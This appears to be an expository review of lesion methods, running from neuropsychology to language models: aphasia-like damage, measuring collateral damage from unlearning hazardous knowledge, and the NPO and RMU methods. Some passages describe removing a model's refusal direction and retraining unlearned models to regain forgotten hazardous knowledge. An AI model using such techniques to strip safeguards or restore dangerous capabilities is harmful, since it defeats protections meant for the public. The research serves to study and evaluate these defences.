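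A lesion may impair one task and spare another only because the first is harder. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) illustrates this problem with a damaged knee. Someone with a bad knee may walk normally but be unable to run, even though walking also depends on the knee. Neuropsychologists value double dissociations because they help rule out difficulty as the explanation. Much of the evidence on vmPFC patients consists of single dissociations, in which intelligence scores hold up but decision-making suffers. The study of 344 patients by Gläscher and colleagues comes closer to a double dissociation, since it linked gambling scores and cognitive control to different regions.

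Damage also seldom stays within one region. Strokes and surgery often cut nerve fibres that pass through the damaged area. Macaques were poor at reversal learning after surgeons used suction to remove their orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps the vmPFC. But when researchers killed the cells there with a toxin that spares passing fibres, the monkeys learned reversals normally. Cut connections may therefore partly explain why vmPFC patients have trouble with reversal learning.

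Even a localized brain injury can disturb healthy tissue far away. The neurologist Constantin von Monakow named this diaschisis in 1914. For example, a stroke on one side of the cerebrum often lowers blood flow and metabolism in the opposite half of the cerebellum, which the stroke didn't damage. Some of a patient's symptoms may then come from a region that looks intact on a scan, and they may fade as that region recovers.

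Reorganisation causes the opposite problem, since an ability may survive a lesion only because other regions have taken it over. Relearning can also exaggerate a dissociation. Bullinaria's simulated networks learned regular and frequent items first and lost them last, so he expects retraining on the original examples to widen the gap between easy and hard items. A patient tested years after an injury may show a different pattern from the one the injury first caused.

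### Testing the inference on systems people understand

The last premise is the most doubtful, because a task can depend on a part whose job has little to do with that task in particular. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed this with the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I. Engineers understand the chip completely, and a simulation of its 3,510 transistors can run old video games. Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. But removing some transistors stopped only one game, so by the usual inference some of them would be "Donkey Kong transistors".

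Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors of a simulated microprocessor one at a time and found some whose loss stopped only one of three video games from starting. It would be wrong to infer that these transistors are specific to that game. They form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use, and a game survives the loss of a circuit it doesn't need. The result would probably not carry over to other games. The error can't be explained by imprecise lesions or by the chip reorganising itself, because neither occurred. Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. They also think a large mammal's brain is far more specialised than the chip, so the experiment may exaggerate how unreliable such inferences are in neurology. The experiment is still a good reason not to call part of a language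 model a "biology component" just because the model fails a biology test without it.

Researchers have used small neural networks to test whether a pattern of errors reveals which part is damaged. Hinton and Shallice (1991), in *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, trained one to turn the spellings of 40 words into features of their meanings. They wanted to reproduce deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people confuse words with related meanings, such as "river" and "ocean", and usually also words that look alike, such as "scandal" and "sandals". Damage to almost any part of the network produced both kinds of error, so the combination did not require two separate injuries. Even damage near the output, far from the letters, sometimes caused purely visual errors.

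This happens because the network settles on a meaning in steps, like a ball rolling into the nearest valley. Damage anywhere in the network can shift the borders between valleys, so a word that starts close to another in spelling or meaning may end up in the other word's valley.

Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, extended this work to a double dissociation between concrete words such as "table" and abstract ones such as "justice". The patient PW read 67% of concrete words but 13% of abstract ones, while CAV read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. Each patient read one kind of word better than the other patient did, so different amounts of damage to a single shared system can't explain both results.

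Concrete words had more features of meaning in their network, so they relied more on a set of "clean-up" units, which pull a rough meaning towards the nearest one the network has learned. Cutting the connections to these units caused more errors on concrete words, and cutting the connections from the letters caused more errors on abstract words, although no part of the network was dedicated to either kind of word. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) concluded that a double dissociation doesn't show that a system has a separate component for each task. He also compared individual lesions of the same size, and the results gave reason for caution about theories based on single patients.

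Chance can produce double dissociations too. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* attributes those in its single-mechanism network to the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose an injury impairs two tasks equally on average, but the difference between a patient's two scores varies across patients with a standard deviation of 10 points. Out of 1,000 patients, about 23 will do at least 20 points worse on the first task than on the second, and about 23 will show the reverse. If only the most striking cases were published, they would look like evidence of two separate systems.

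Bullinaria disputes how much these results show. He points out that the two sets of connections in Plaut's network have different functions, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as a module. He also argues that small networks are misleading because removing a single unit can change the output drastically. In his simulations, apparent double dissociations became single dissociations as network size increased.

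This objection may apply to Malharin and colleagues, who damaged 100 copies of a network with only 164 units. Cutting its spelling connections usually hurt abstract words more, but some copies showed the reverse at every level of damage. However, Bullinaria himself describes a case where damage spread across a whole network produced a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones. A double dissociation is therefore evidence that two tasks depend on a system in different ways, but it doesn't establish that each task has its own part of the system. Chater similarly concludes that neuropsychological deficits can constrain a theory, but that each case needs to be judged on its merits.

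### Language models with symptoms of aphasia

Several groups have recently damaged language models and compared the results with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and little grammar but understand fairly well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense.

The closest match between models and patients comes from picture naming. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, damaged LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes pictures as well as text. They multiplied the weights of 10–100% of the units in one of its 40 layers by random noise. The model then named pictures from a clinical test that 278 people with aphasia had taken. A classifier sorted the answers into seven categories, including correct answers, related words ("corn" for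 peas) and invented words. For 97.8% of the patients, at least one damaged version of the model matched the patient's results in six or more categories.

That figure overstates the resemblance, because the search covered 4,000 kinds of damage with 50 random draws of each, which gave every patient 200,000 chances of a match. Yang and colleagues ran a stricter comparison with only five kinds of damage per patient. These matched 34.9% of patients in six or more categories, compared with 25.8% for artificial profiles in which each category's score was drawn separately. The model's errors therefore occur in combinations somewhat like those of patients, but much of the match comes from searching so many profiles.

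A follow-up, *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the damaged model and the patients have trouble with the same pictures. It used data from 88 patients and split the answers into eight categories. In six of them, the model's error rates across pictures correlated with the patients' at 0.32 to 0.50, or about 10–25% shared variation. The correlations were not significant for the other two categories, which were real words that sound like the target ("mat" for "cat") and invented words that don't resemble it.

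The researchers had predicted that these two would not match, because LLaVA produces pieces of written words and has no stage for assembling speech sounds. A prediction from a known difference in mechanism is stronger evidence than a resemblance found by searching. Still, the model resembled the patients mostly in which pictures were hard. If failures to respond are excluded, the patients' most common type of error on a picture never matched the model's.

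Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, tried to produce particular types of aphasia in language models. They used an ordinary model, OLMo, and a related one, OLMoE, whose layers each contain 64 small networks called experts, eight of which process each token. To choose targets, they trained copies of the models on transcripts of people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and recorded which units contributed most to training. They then overwrote up to 2% of these units in the original models with random numbers and scored the models on a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test.

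The targeted lesions lowered the scores more than random lesions of the same size. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesions also did more harm than the Broca lesions, while in OLMo the two ended up about equally harmful. But the overall score measures the severity of an aphasia, not its type. The evidence that the lesions produced two distinct types comes mainly from sample answers, such as a Broca-lesioned OLMoE replying to "How are you today?" with little more than "Yes".

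Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, found much less resemblance. They zeroed between a quarter and all of the numbers in one weight matrix at a time, in five models with about a billion parameters each. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked the outputs for a list of aphasia symptoms, and did the same for 6,000 samples of human speech, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia. The same symptoms appeared in very different proportions:

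| Symptom | Human samples | Lesioned models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

In a smaller set that speech therapists had labelled, 50 of 306 human samples fitted a classical type of aphasia, but none of the 255 model samples did. Roll and colleagues did find that the effects depended on the kind of component damaged. Damage to the feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each token separately, tended to make the output vague, formulaic or off-topic. Damage to attention more often affected fluency. The loops come partly from always choosing the most likely next token, as Roll and colleagues acknowledge, so the gap in that row would probably shrink with a different way of generating text.

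*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) helps to explain the disagreement. The researchers searched 11 models for sets of attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer, that could be switched off to make a model retell Cinderella, or explain how to make a sandwich, like someone with aphasia. They trained a classifier with a separate category for scrambled output to avoid mistaking gibberish for aphasia. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts. But for the same model and task, the lesions meant to produce Broca's aphasia and those meant to produce Wernicke's typically shared about half their heads, an example of entanglement. The lesions also damaged the model's language on other prompts, but only one of 184 scored answers showed the intended type of aphasia.

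The studies therefore disagree partly because they looked for different things. Some searched for damage that matches a patient or a type of aphasia, and usually found it. Roll and colleagues examined lesions across many components and layers, and found mostly symptoms that don't combine as they do in people, though a few selected lesions looked more human. These findings are compatible, since a researcher who searches hard enough can make a model imitate an aphasia, but such a match is weak evidence that the model and the brain are organised similarly.

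### Where the comparison with brains holds and where it breaks

In some ways language models are much better subjects for lesion studies than people. A researcher can copy a model, damage one copy and give both the same questions. Neurologists rarely have such a close comparison. H.M. had taken an intelligence test before his operation, but nobody tested Gage before his accident. A researcher can also choose exactly which weights to change in a model and repeat the experiment with as many random lesions as needed.

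Random controls can overturn an appealing result. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* reports an attempt to reverse lesions by deleting the matching aphasia direction from the activations. This removed the aphasia-like answer in 53 of 54 cases, but 52 of the new answers were gibberish, and deleting a random direction removed the aphasia-like answer almost as often.

A damaged model's weights also stay fixed between tests unless someone trains it again, so it doesn't recover on its own. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, damaged some of OLMoE's experts, froze them, and trained the intact ones on everyday conversations, after which the model recovered part of its language ability. Developers who fine-tune a model after removing something could likewise repair collateral damage, or bring back what they meant to remove.

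Compensation can also happen immediately, without any training. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair. Each layer's input is the running total of what earlier layers added, so a later layer may add more when an earlier contribution is missing. Suppose an early component adds 3 points to the model's score for the correct next word, and a later one adds 1 because the answer is already clear. If a researcher deletes the early component and the later one then adds 3, the total falls only from 4 to 3, which makes the early component look a third as important as it was.

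Roll and colleagues found that damaging a single layer of a model with 7 billion parameters caused no detectable symptoms, but damaging several layers at once did. This is consistent with self-repair, but also with redundancy, where several layers had been doing the same work all along. In either case, a model that passes a test after a part is deleted may have been using that part before the deletion.

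Ablation can also make a component look more important than it is. It may produce activations unlike any that occurred in training, and the model may then fail because its later layers can't handle them. This is the out-of-distribution objection. For example, suppose a component's output always lies between 9 and 11. Setting it to 0 removes the information it carried, but also gives later layers a value far outside the usual range. Setting it to its average, 10, removes the information while keeping the value within that range.

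The same correction works for directions. Mean ablation deletes a direction r as plain ablation does, then adds back the average measurement μ along it:

x' = x − (r·x)r + μr

In the earlier example, where r = (0.6, 0.8), plain ablation left (0.8, −0.6). If μ = 1.5, mean ablation gives (0.8, −0.6) + 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.7, 0.6). The component along r is then 1.5 for every text. As a related check, Roll and colleagues replaced weights with their average instead of zero and found similar symptoms. This only partly answers the objection to their results, since average weights can also produce unfamiliar activations.

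The objection matters less to someone who wants to know whether a removal has harmed a model. If a developer releases the model after the removal, users get the worse answers whatever caused them. But the cause affects whether the developer could have avoided the harm. If mean ablation removes the target just as well and leaves the other abilities intact, then plain ablation did damage that removing the target didn't require.

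## What counts as collateral damage and how it is measured

Many differences between a model before and after a removal are not collateral damage, which covers only loss or change outside the target that the removal did not require. Suppose a developer tries to remove a model's knowledge of how to make a virus more transmissible, and a tester then finds five differences:

| Difference after the removal | What it is |
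|---|---|
| The model can't say how to make a virus spread more easily | Intended loss |
| It can't say which mutations helped known viruses spread between mammals | Entailed loss |
| It explains photosynthesis correctly, but in different words | Harmless change |
| It scores lower in history because the tester ran it on different software | Artefact |
| It can't explain how vaccines work | Collateral damage |

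### Four things that are not collateral damage

A tester can recognise the intended loss only if the developer has specified exactly what the model should lose. Yoon and colleagues point out that a request to forget bomb-making could cover only step-by-step instructions or much of ordinary chemistry. Losing that chemistry would be collateral damage on the narrow reading but a success on the broad one, so the developer should settle the boundary before testing.

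Entailed loss is the loss of something a model can't keep if the target is really gone. For example, a model that has forgotten that Paris is the capital of France shouldn't still know that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital, even if it knows that the tower is in Paris. Dual-use knowledge raises the same problem. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) separates unavoidable side effects from incidental ones. If a model can rebuild a hazardous capability from harmless knowledge, fully removing the capability means removing some of that knowledge too. But an unlearning method may also suppress two concepts together only because they often appear in the same texts, and only this incidental loss is collateral damage.

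Entailed loss still makes the model less useful to users, but no better method could prevent it. It is hard to distinguish from collateral damage in practice, partly because the amount of entailed loss depends on the model. A model that reasons well can presumably reconstruct the target from less information, so more of its ordinary knowledge has to be removed.

Harmless changes are common. In the experiment described earlier, even deleting a random direction changed the wording of most responses. A change to a capability is harmless if the answers are right as often as before. A change to a disposition is harmless if the behavior stays within the range that suits the task. A little more hedging may be harmless in a chatbot that answers medical questions but a nuisance in one that writes advertisements.

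Artefacts come from the software or the test. In a study of refusal removal, *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had to discard a full run because an outdated template had garbled the model's instructions. Other artefacts come from how a test averages its results. A model's loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so a probability of one in ten gives a loss of 2.3 and a probability of one in a million gives 13.8. If a removal lowered the probability of one token in 20 from one in ten to one in a million, average loss would rise by 11.5 ÷ 20 ≈ 0.58 and perplexity by about 78%, even if the other 19 predictions stayed the same.

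In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) switched off part of a network to remove a topic. Before measuring the loss, they trained a small correction to the scores the model gives to tokens, so that a few extremely low probabilities wouldn't look like a broad loss of knowledge.

### Three models to compare with

What a tester compares the model with determines whether they can tell if the removal required a given loss. Most tests use the original model. This comparison is easy to run and relevant to users, who will notice if the new version is worse. But it can't separate collateral damage from loss that any successful removal would have caused.

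A stricter reference is the one in Yoon and colleagues' definition of unlearning, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Let F be the forget set, Θ′ the model after unlearning, and Θ_R a model retrained on everything except F. Training is partly random, so each of these is a distribution of possible models, written ℒ(Θ′) and ℒ(Θ_R). Unlearning succeeds if

Dist(ℒ(Θ′), ℒ(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

where Dist measures how different the two distributions are, in their weights or their behaviour, and τ is the difference the tester will tolerate.

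Under this definition, a model must also lose any general ability it gained from the forget set. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission. If those texts improved the model's general mathematical ability, unlearning them should remove that improvement. The loss looks like damage when the model is compared with the original, but not when it is compared with a model retrained without those texts, which would be equally weak.

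In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) also use retraining as the reference, counting a loss as collateral forgetting only if retraining would have avoided it. They made image classifiers forget the handwritten digit 9. Compared with a retrained network, the classifiers lost the most accuracy on the digits they represented most similarly to a 9, so the removal had not required those losses.

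Shilov and colleagues provide a real case where the two references give different results. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, and another without the articles classified as biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The second model was worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. If unlearning biology turned the first model into exactly the second, its worse predictions in those fields would count as damage relative to the original model, but not relative to the retrained one.

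The retrained model was also slightly better than the original on culture, geography and history. Both models were trained for the same number of steps, so the one trained without biology had more training on other subjects. An unlearning method that left the original's knowledge of history untouched would therefore seem to have slightly damaged it when compared with the retrained model. A tester has to decide whether the retrained model should match the original's total amount of training or only its training on the remaining texts.

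Retraining takes a lot of compute, but it is possible for models of moderate size. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on dual-use biology, and observed no loss of unrelated capabilities. They released the models, so other researchers can use them as references. Their stronger keyword filter dropped 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase, so the model trained with it probably lacks a good deal besides hazardous knowledge. When nobody can retrain, Yoon and colleagues recommend naming a substitute, such as the last version of the model saved before it was trained on the forget set. For refusal, that could be the version from before safety training, although safety training usually teaches other habits too.

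Objections to using a retrained model as the reference are that it may still know the target from other documents, or may invent answers because it lacks the evidence. Yoon and colleagues reply that both outcomes are acceptable if the aim is to undo the influence of particular data. This reply works well for a privacy request, where someone wants certain records deleted, but is weak for hazardous knowledge, which a developer wants removed wherever the model learned it. The original model, with an allowance for entailed loss, is usually a more useful reference in that case.

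### Damage that appears only after further training

Both of these references can miss a loss of the ability to learn. Fine-tuning after release can bring back removed knowledge, so some developers train models to resist relearning. But a model that has become bad at learning anything will also resist relearning, and it may still do well on every test of what it already knows.

*Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing the model with a reference that has received the same later training. If θ₀ is the unlearned model and Δ is the change in its weights from later training, this reference is θ₀ + Δ. A developer who wants to make the model resist relearning while protecting the rest of it could instead compare the updated model with θ₀, but then everything it learned from the later training would count as a departure to correct. Comparing it with θ₀ + Δ cancels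 out what both models learned from that training, leaving only the effect of the defence against relearning.

Their method, Update-Matched Unlearning, repeats the following steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the defended model on the forgotten answers and record how its weights change.
2. Apply the recorded change to the defended model and to a frozen copy of θ₀.
3. Train the defended model to keep failing on the target after the change, while matching the updated copy of θ₀ on everything else.

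At the end, the developer briefly tests several saved versions on a new task and uses the results to choose which to release.

The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B after it unlearned facts about fictional authors. The defences differ only in the reference. "Target regained" is the model's score on forgotten answers after an attacker retrains it on a tenth of the forget set. Before this attack, the unlearned models scored 18 to 19. The last column gives the model's accuracy at sorting news articles by topic after it is trained on that task.

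| Model | Retained knowledge | Target regained | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.54 | – | 86.72 |
| Unlearned, no defence | 89.36 | 45.41 | 82.03 |
| Defence compared with θ₀ | 93.12 | 23.89 | 78.91 |
| Defence compared with θ₀ + Δ | 92.91 | 24.98 | 85.16 |

The model in the third row scores within half a point of the original on retained knowledge, the usual test for damage, but after the same training on news articles it is nearly eight points worse. A developer who tested only what the model already knew would have missed this difference.

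Switching the reference from θ₀ to θ₀ + Δ raised accuracy on the news task by 5 to 6 points in all four combinations of model and benchmark that Li and colleagues tested. They also tried enforcing the comparison with θ₀ less strictly, which helped the model learn but let more of the target return. The models had only 3 and 4 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in larger ones.

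### Measuring how far the damage spreads

A single average can hide severe damage in one area. If a model lost 50 points in one of MMLU's 57 subjects and nothing in the others, its average across subjects would fall by less than one point. Rinberg and colleagues therefore measure change separately for each concept. Let U(θ, c) be how well the original model θ does on concept c, such as its share of correct answers, and let θ′ be the model after the removal. The change in utility is

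Δ_U(c) = U(θ, c) − U(θ′, c)

A positive value is a loss. The ripple function averages this change over all the concepts c′ at a distance x from the target c:

R(x) = average of Δ_U(c′) over concepts with d(c, c′) = x

Suppose a model originally answers 70% of questions correctly at every distance. After a removal, it gets 40% right on the closest concepts, 62% on moderately related ones and 69% on distant ones. The ripple function falls from 30 points to 8 and then to 1. A removal that lowered accuracy by 13 points at every distance would have the same average drop but a flat curve.

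The result depends on how the tester measures distance. Rinberg and colleagues measured the distance of Wikipedia articles from the target, either by the similarity of vectors that represent their content or by their rank in a search for the target. Both measures are imperfect. The article ranked closest to the herbicide Agent Orange is about an album of the same name, and the seventh is about the colour orange. When people judged which of two topics was closer to a third, they agreed with the ranking 85–97% of the time if one topic was close and the other distant, but no more often than chance if both were distant. The overall shape of the curves is therefore more reliable than their details.

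Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods with about 353,000 multiple-choice questions and found the largest losses near the target. Such questions measure whether a model can pick out a fact, so they may miss damage to its ability to explain or apply it. The ripple function can also hide damage by averaging, because a 20-point loss on one concept and a 20-point gain on another at the same distance from the target cancel out.

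A removal that barely affects its target will usually do little harm elsewhere, so it is also useful to compare the damage with the forgetting achieved. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, do this with the collateral ratio:

ρ = log(perplexity after ÷ perplexity before, on other text) ÷ log(perplexity after ÷ perplexity before, on the forget set)

The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss per token, so ρ is the rise in loss on other text divided by the rise in loss on the forget set. A value of 0 means loss on the other text did not change, 1 means it rose as much as on the forget set, and a value above 1 means it rose more.

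In one experiment, Su and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B unlearn sets of Wikipedia passages by gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the forget set worse. Perplexity rose on average by a factor of 5.20 on the forget set, 3.80 on other text from the same domain and 2.42 on text from distant domains. These averages give

- same domain: log 3.80 ÷ log 5.20 ≈ 1.335 ÷ 1.649 ≈ 0.81
- distant domains: log 2.42 ÷ log 5.20 ≈ 0.884 ÷ 1.649 ≈ 0.54

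The calculation is illustrative because it takes a ratio of average changes. Su and colleagues compute ρ separately for each pair of forget set and test set, and the average of those values may differ from that ratio. They also try to predict ρ before any unlearning.

Damage can look smaller when it is measured by accuracy. Su and colleagues also gave the original model and the unlearned versions multiple-choice questions about the passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same domain and 2.9 on distant domains. The losses outside the forget set were about 39% and 31% as large as the loss on it, well below what ρ suggests. The domains rank in the same order on both measures, but the removal looks more selective by accuracy than by ρ.

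ρ also becomes unreliable when a removal is gentle. With two milder methods, perplexity on the forget set rose by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.65. At 1.05, a factor of 1.02 on other text gives a ρ of 0.41, and a factor of 1.03 gives 0.61, so a tiny error in measurement changes the verdict. Reports of ρ should therefore include the two perplexity ratios.

### Lost knowledge and hidden knowledge

To tell erased knowledge from knowledge that a model still has but no longer expresses, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, briefly retrained models after unlearning. They used no more examples than the forget set contained, and drew them from the forget set, the retained data or unrelated text. If E(θ, T) is a model's score on task T, they compare two drops:

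- after unlearning: E(original, T) − E(unlearned, T)
- after retraining: E(original, T) − E(retrained, T)

Xu and colleagues call forgetting "catastrophic" if the first drop is large on retained tasks as well as on the target, and "reversible" if the second drop is close to zero on the target. The ideal removal is irreversible but not catastrophic, so it permanently removes the target and leaves everything else intact. They found this very hard to achieve.

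Forgetting was usually reversible after a single unlearning request. In Yi-6B, for example, one method cut accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate, and one pass of training on that set brought it back to about 77%. After many requests, accuracy sometimes collapsed on both the forget set and the retained data. Brief retraining restored both when settings were moderate, but neither recovered after around 100 requests at high learning rates.

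Recovery is weaker evidence when the retraining uses the forget set, since the model may simply have learned the material again. A tester can check this by training a model that never had the knowledge on the same data and comparing how quickly the two models learn. When Shilov and colleagues did this for biology, a model that had unlearned it with a standard method returned to the original model's loss in 50 training steps, while a model trained without biology articles needed 325. The unlearned model must therefore have kept much of its biology knowledge.

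The same test can show whether harmless knowledge outside the target is lost or only hidden.

### What a sound test needs

A test should cover dispositions as well as capabilities, since one can change without the other. Using a task on which skill makes little difference helps to measure dispositions. Fafuła had models bet on whether shares would rise or fall in the following week. This is close to a coin flip, so a consistent difference in their bets reflects inclination more than ability. The bets shifted after refusal was removed, even though the models followed instructions about as well as before.

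If the removal deletes a direction, the tester should also delete a random one to measure how much harm comes from interfering with the model at all. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports this control for six models on 1,000 MMLU questions. The largest change was in Qwen3-32B, which scored 74.7% originally, 72.6% without its refusal direction and 74.8% without a random one.

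Deleting a random direction is a weaker control than it looks, because it may be harmless simply by changing so little. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts for only 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length on average, and a direction fitted to real differences between texts will often account for more. A better control would also include random changes of the same size as the one under test.

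Both models should run on identical software, with the same prompt template, sampling settings and numerical precision. A template can alter a prompt before it reaches the model, so giving both programs the same prompt isn't enough. Fafuła compared the text each model received, token by token.

The number of samples determines how small an effect the test can detect. Qwen3-32B's drop of 2.1 points is a net loss of 21 correct answers out of 1,000. Whether that is more than chance depends on how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If 100 changed, chance would typically produce a net difference of about √100 = 10, so a loss of 21 would be fairly good evidence of harm. If 400 changed, chance would typically produce a difference of about 20, so the same loss would be weak evidence. Testers should therefore report how many answers changed in each direction as well as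 the two scores.

Repeated samples also add less information when they aren't independent. Fafuła collected 21,600 bets, but they covered only 18 weeks, and share prices tend to rise and fall together within a week. The study therefore calculates its margins of error by resampling whole weeks, which makes them wider than if it had treated each bet as independent.

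## What else is lost when knowledge is unlearned

Most unlearning methods minimise L_f + λL_r, the sum of a forgetting term and a weighted retain term. They differ mainly in the forgetting term, which strongly affects how much else the model loses.

### Gradient ascent and NPO

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. It makes the forget set less probable, by minimising

L_f = average of log p(y|x) over the forget set

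where p(y|x) is the probability the model gives to answer y after prompt x. If training on these examples put the knowledge in, the reasoning goes, then running the process backwards should take it out.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. Lowering an answer's probability from one in ten to one in a hundred reduces the loss by 2.3, and so does lowering it from one in a million to one in ten million. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) analyze a simple classifier in *Negative Preference Optimization*, where the size of the weight updates is proportional to 1 − p, and p is the probability of the answer. Ordinary training raises p towards 1, so the updates shrink as the model learns, but gradient ascent lowers p towards 0, so the updates grow towards their maximum size and stay there even after the model has unlearned the answer.

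Removing knowledge from a model can destroy its general abilities, which some researchers call catastrophic collapse. They tested this mainly on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 fictional authors. Researchers first teach a model about these authors, then try to remove that knowledge. When they used gradient ascent alone to remove 5% of the authors from Llama 2 7B, the model's general performance quickly fell to zero and it wrote gibberish. Its answers about the forgotten authors briefly became more like those of a model that had never seen them, then became less similar again.

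Negative preference optimization (NPO) is their remedy. It adapts a method that trains a model to prefer one answer over another, and keeps only the answer to avoid:

L_f = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β) over the forget set

Here p₀ is the original model's probability for the same answer, and β is a positive constant. This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the one from gradient ascent, with each example multiplied by a weight

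w = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

At the start, p = p₀ and w = 1, so NPO and gradient ascent begin identically. With β = 1, w falls to 0.18 when an answer is a tenth as likely as it was at the start, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely, so examples the model has already forgotten almost stop affecting its weights. With β = 0.1, w is still 0.77 when the answer is a hundredth as likely, and NPO approaches gradient ascent as β approaches zero.

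Zhang and colleagues also prove, for a simple logistic model, that the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. Taking a hundred times as many steps multiplies the distance by about a hundred under gradient ascent, but adds only a roughly fixed amount under NPO.

Neither loss protects performance on the retain set, so developers usually add a term that does. This can be the ordinary training loss on the retain set, or a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities on retain examples have moved from the original model's. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, NPO with ordinary retain training was the only method that both kept most of the model's general performance and gave answers statistically hard to tell from a retrained model's.

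Raising the weight on the retain term from 0 to 2 also improved forgetting, bringing the model closer to the retrained one on the forget set, but raising it from 2 to 5 undid some of the gain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain examples preserve the form of an answer, so the model writes a fluent sentence with the wrong details, much as a retrained model would. TOFU is probably an easy case, though, because its invented authors have few links to anything else a model knows, unlike dangerous biology, which has many links to ordinary biology.

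Even on TOFU, NPO can affect unrelated text. Both NPO and gradient ascent lower the probability of whole answers, which consist mostly of ordinary words. A model that forgets that John Doe is a carpenter should still write "carpenter" where the word belongs. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 100 Wikipedia passages, looking at tokens that also occurred in the forget set. After NPO, the probabilities of these tokens were on average 0.12 lower than in a model fine-tuned only on the retain set, and some fell from nearly 1 to 0.

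Because the comparison model had never seen the forget set, successful forgetting didn't require this loss. Scholten and colleagues' own method avoided it, with changes in probability centred on zero. The method fine-tunes the model on answers it has generated itself, favouring those that differ most from its original answer. The test is direct, although they were comparing NPO with a method they had invented, and the size of the distortion probably depends on how strongly NPO is applied.

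### RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark*, which supplied the test of hazardous knowledge, also introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). RMU works on the model's activations instead of its answers. Its loss, as *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) sets it out, is

L = average of ‖h − c·u‖² over forget tokens + λ × average of ‖h − h₀‖² over retain tokens

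where h is the activation at a chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's activation there, u is a random vector of length 1, and c sets how long the target vector is. The double bars with a square stand for squared distance. Training goes as follows:

1. Draw u once and keep it fixed. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), its entries come from random numbers between 0 and 1.
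2. Run the model on hazardous text and adjust some of its lower layers to push the activation towards c·u, which carries no information about the text.
3. Run it on harmless text and pull the activation back to what it was in the original model.

After training, the later layers receive noise that contains little usable information whenever the text is about the target. On retain text, their input and output are almost the same as before.

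RMU depends on the model's lower layers to separate hazardous text from other text, and they do so crudely. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* reports that RMU is very sensitive to keywords. Once a hazardous concept appears in a prompt, the activations for every later token are distorted too. A student who mentions a virus in the first line of a question could therefore get nonsense in reply, whatever the rest of the question is about.

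*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random target vector with a direction associated with truth in two 7-billion-parameter models. The models still unlearned, but they also did better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. This side effect was welcome, but it means that a method for removing knowledge can also change a disposition, depending on the target vector.

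### Damage near the target and far from it

Rinberg and colleagues used the ripple function to compare eight unlearning methods. All eight did the most harm near the target, but the damage spread further with some than with others. The researchers tested versions of Llama 3 8B that others had already trained to forget the biology in WMDP, using 352,961 questions about topics at increasing distances from 584 topics in that test. The original model's accuracy was high at every distance, while accuracy recovered further from the target in nearly all the unlearned versions.

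The damage spread furthest with GradDiff and TAR. Accuracy dropped steeply and stayed low even on topics far from the unlearned material. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. TAR trains a model to resist attempts to teach it the material again. With ELM, which trains a model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject, accuracy recovered smoothly as topics became more distant. In earlier tests, the same eight methods had caused only small losses on MMLU.

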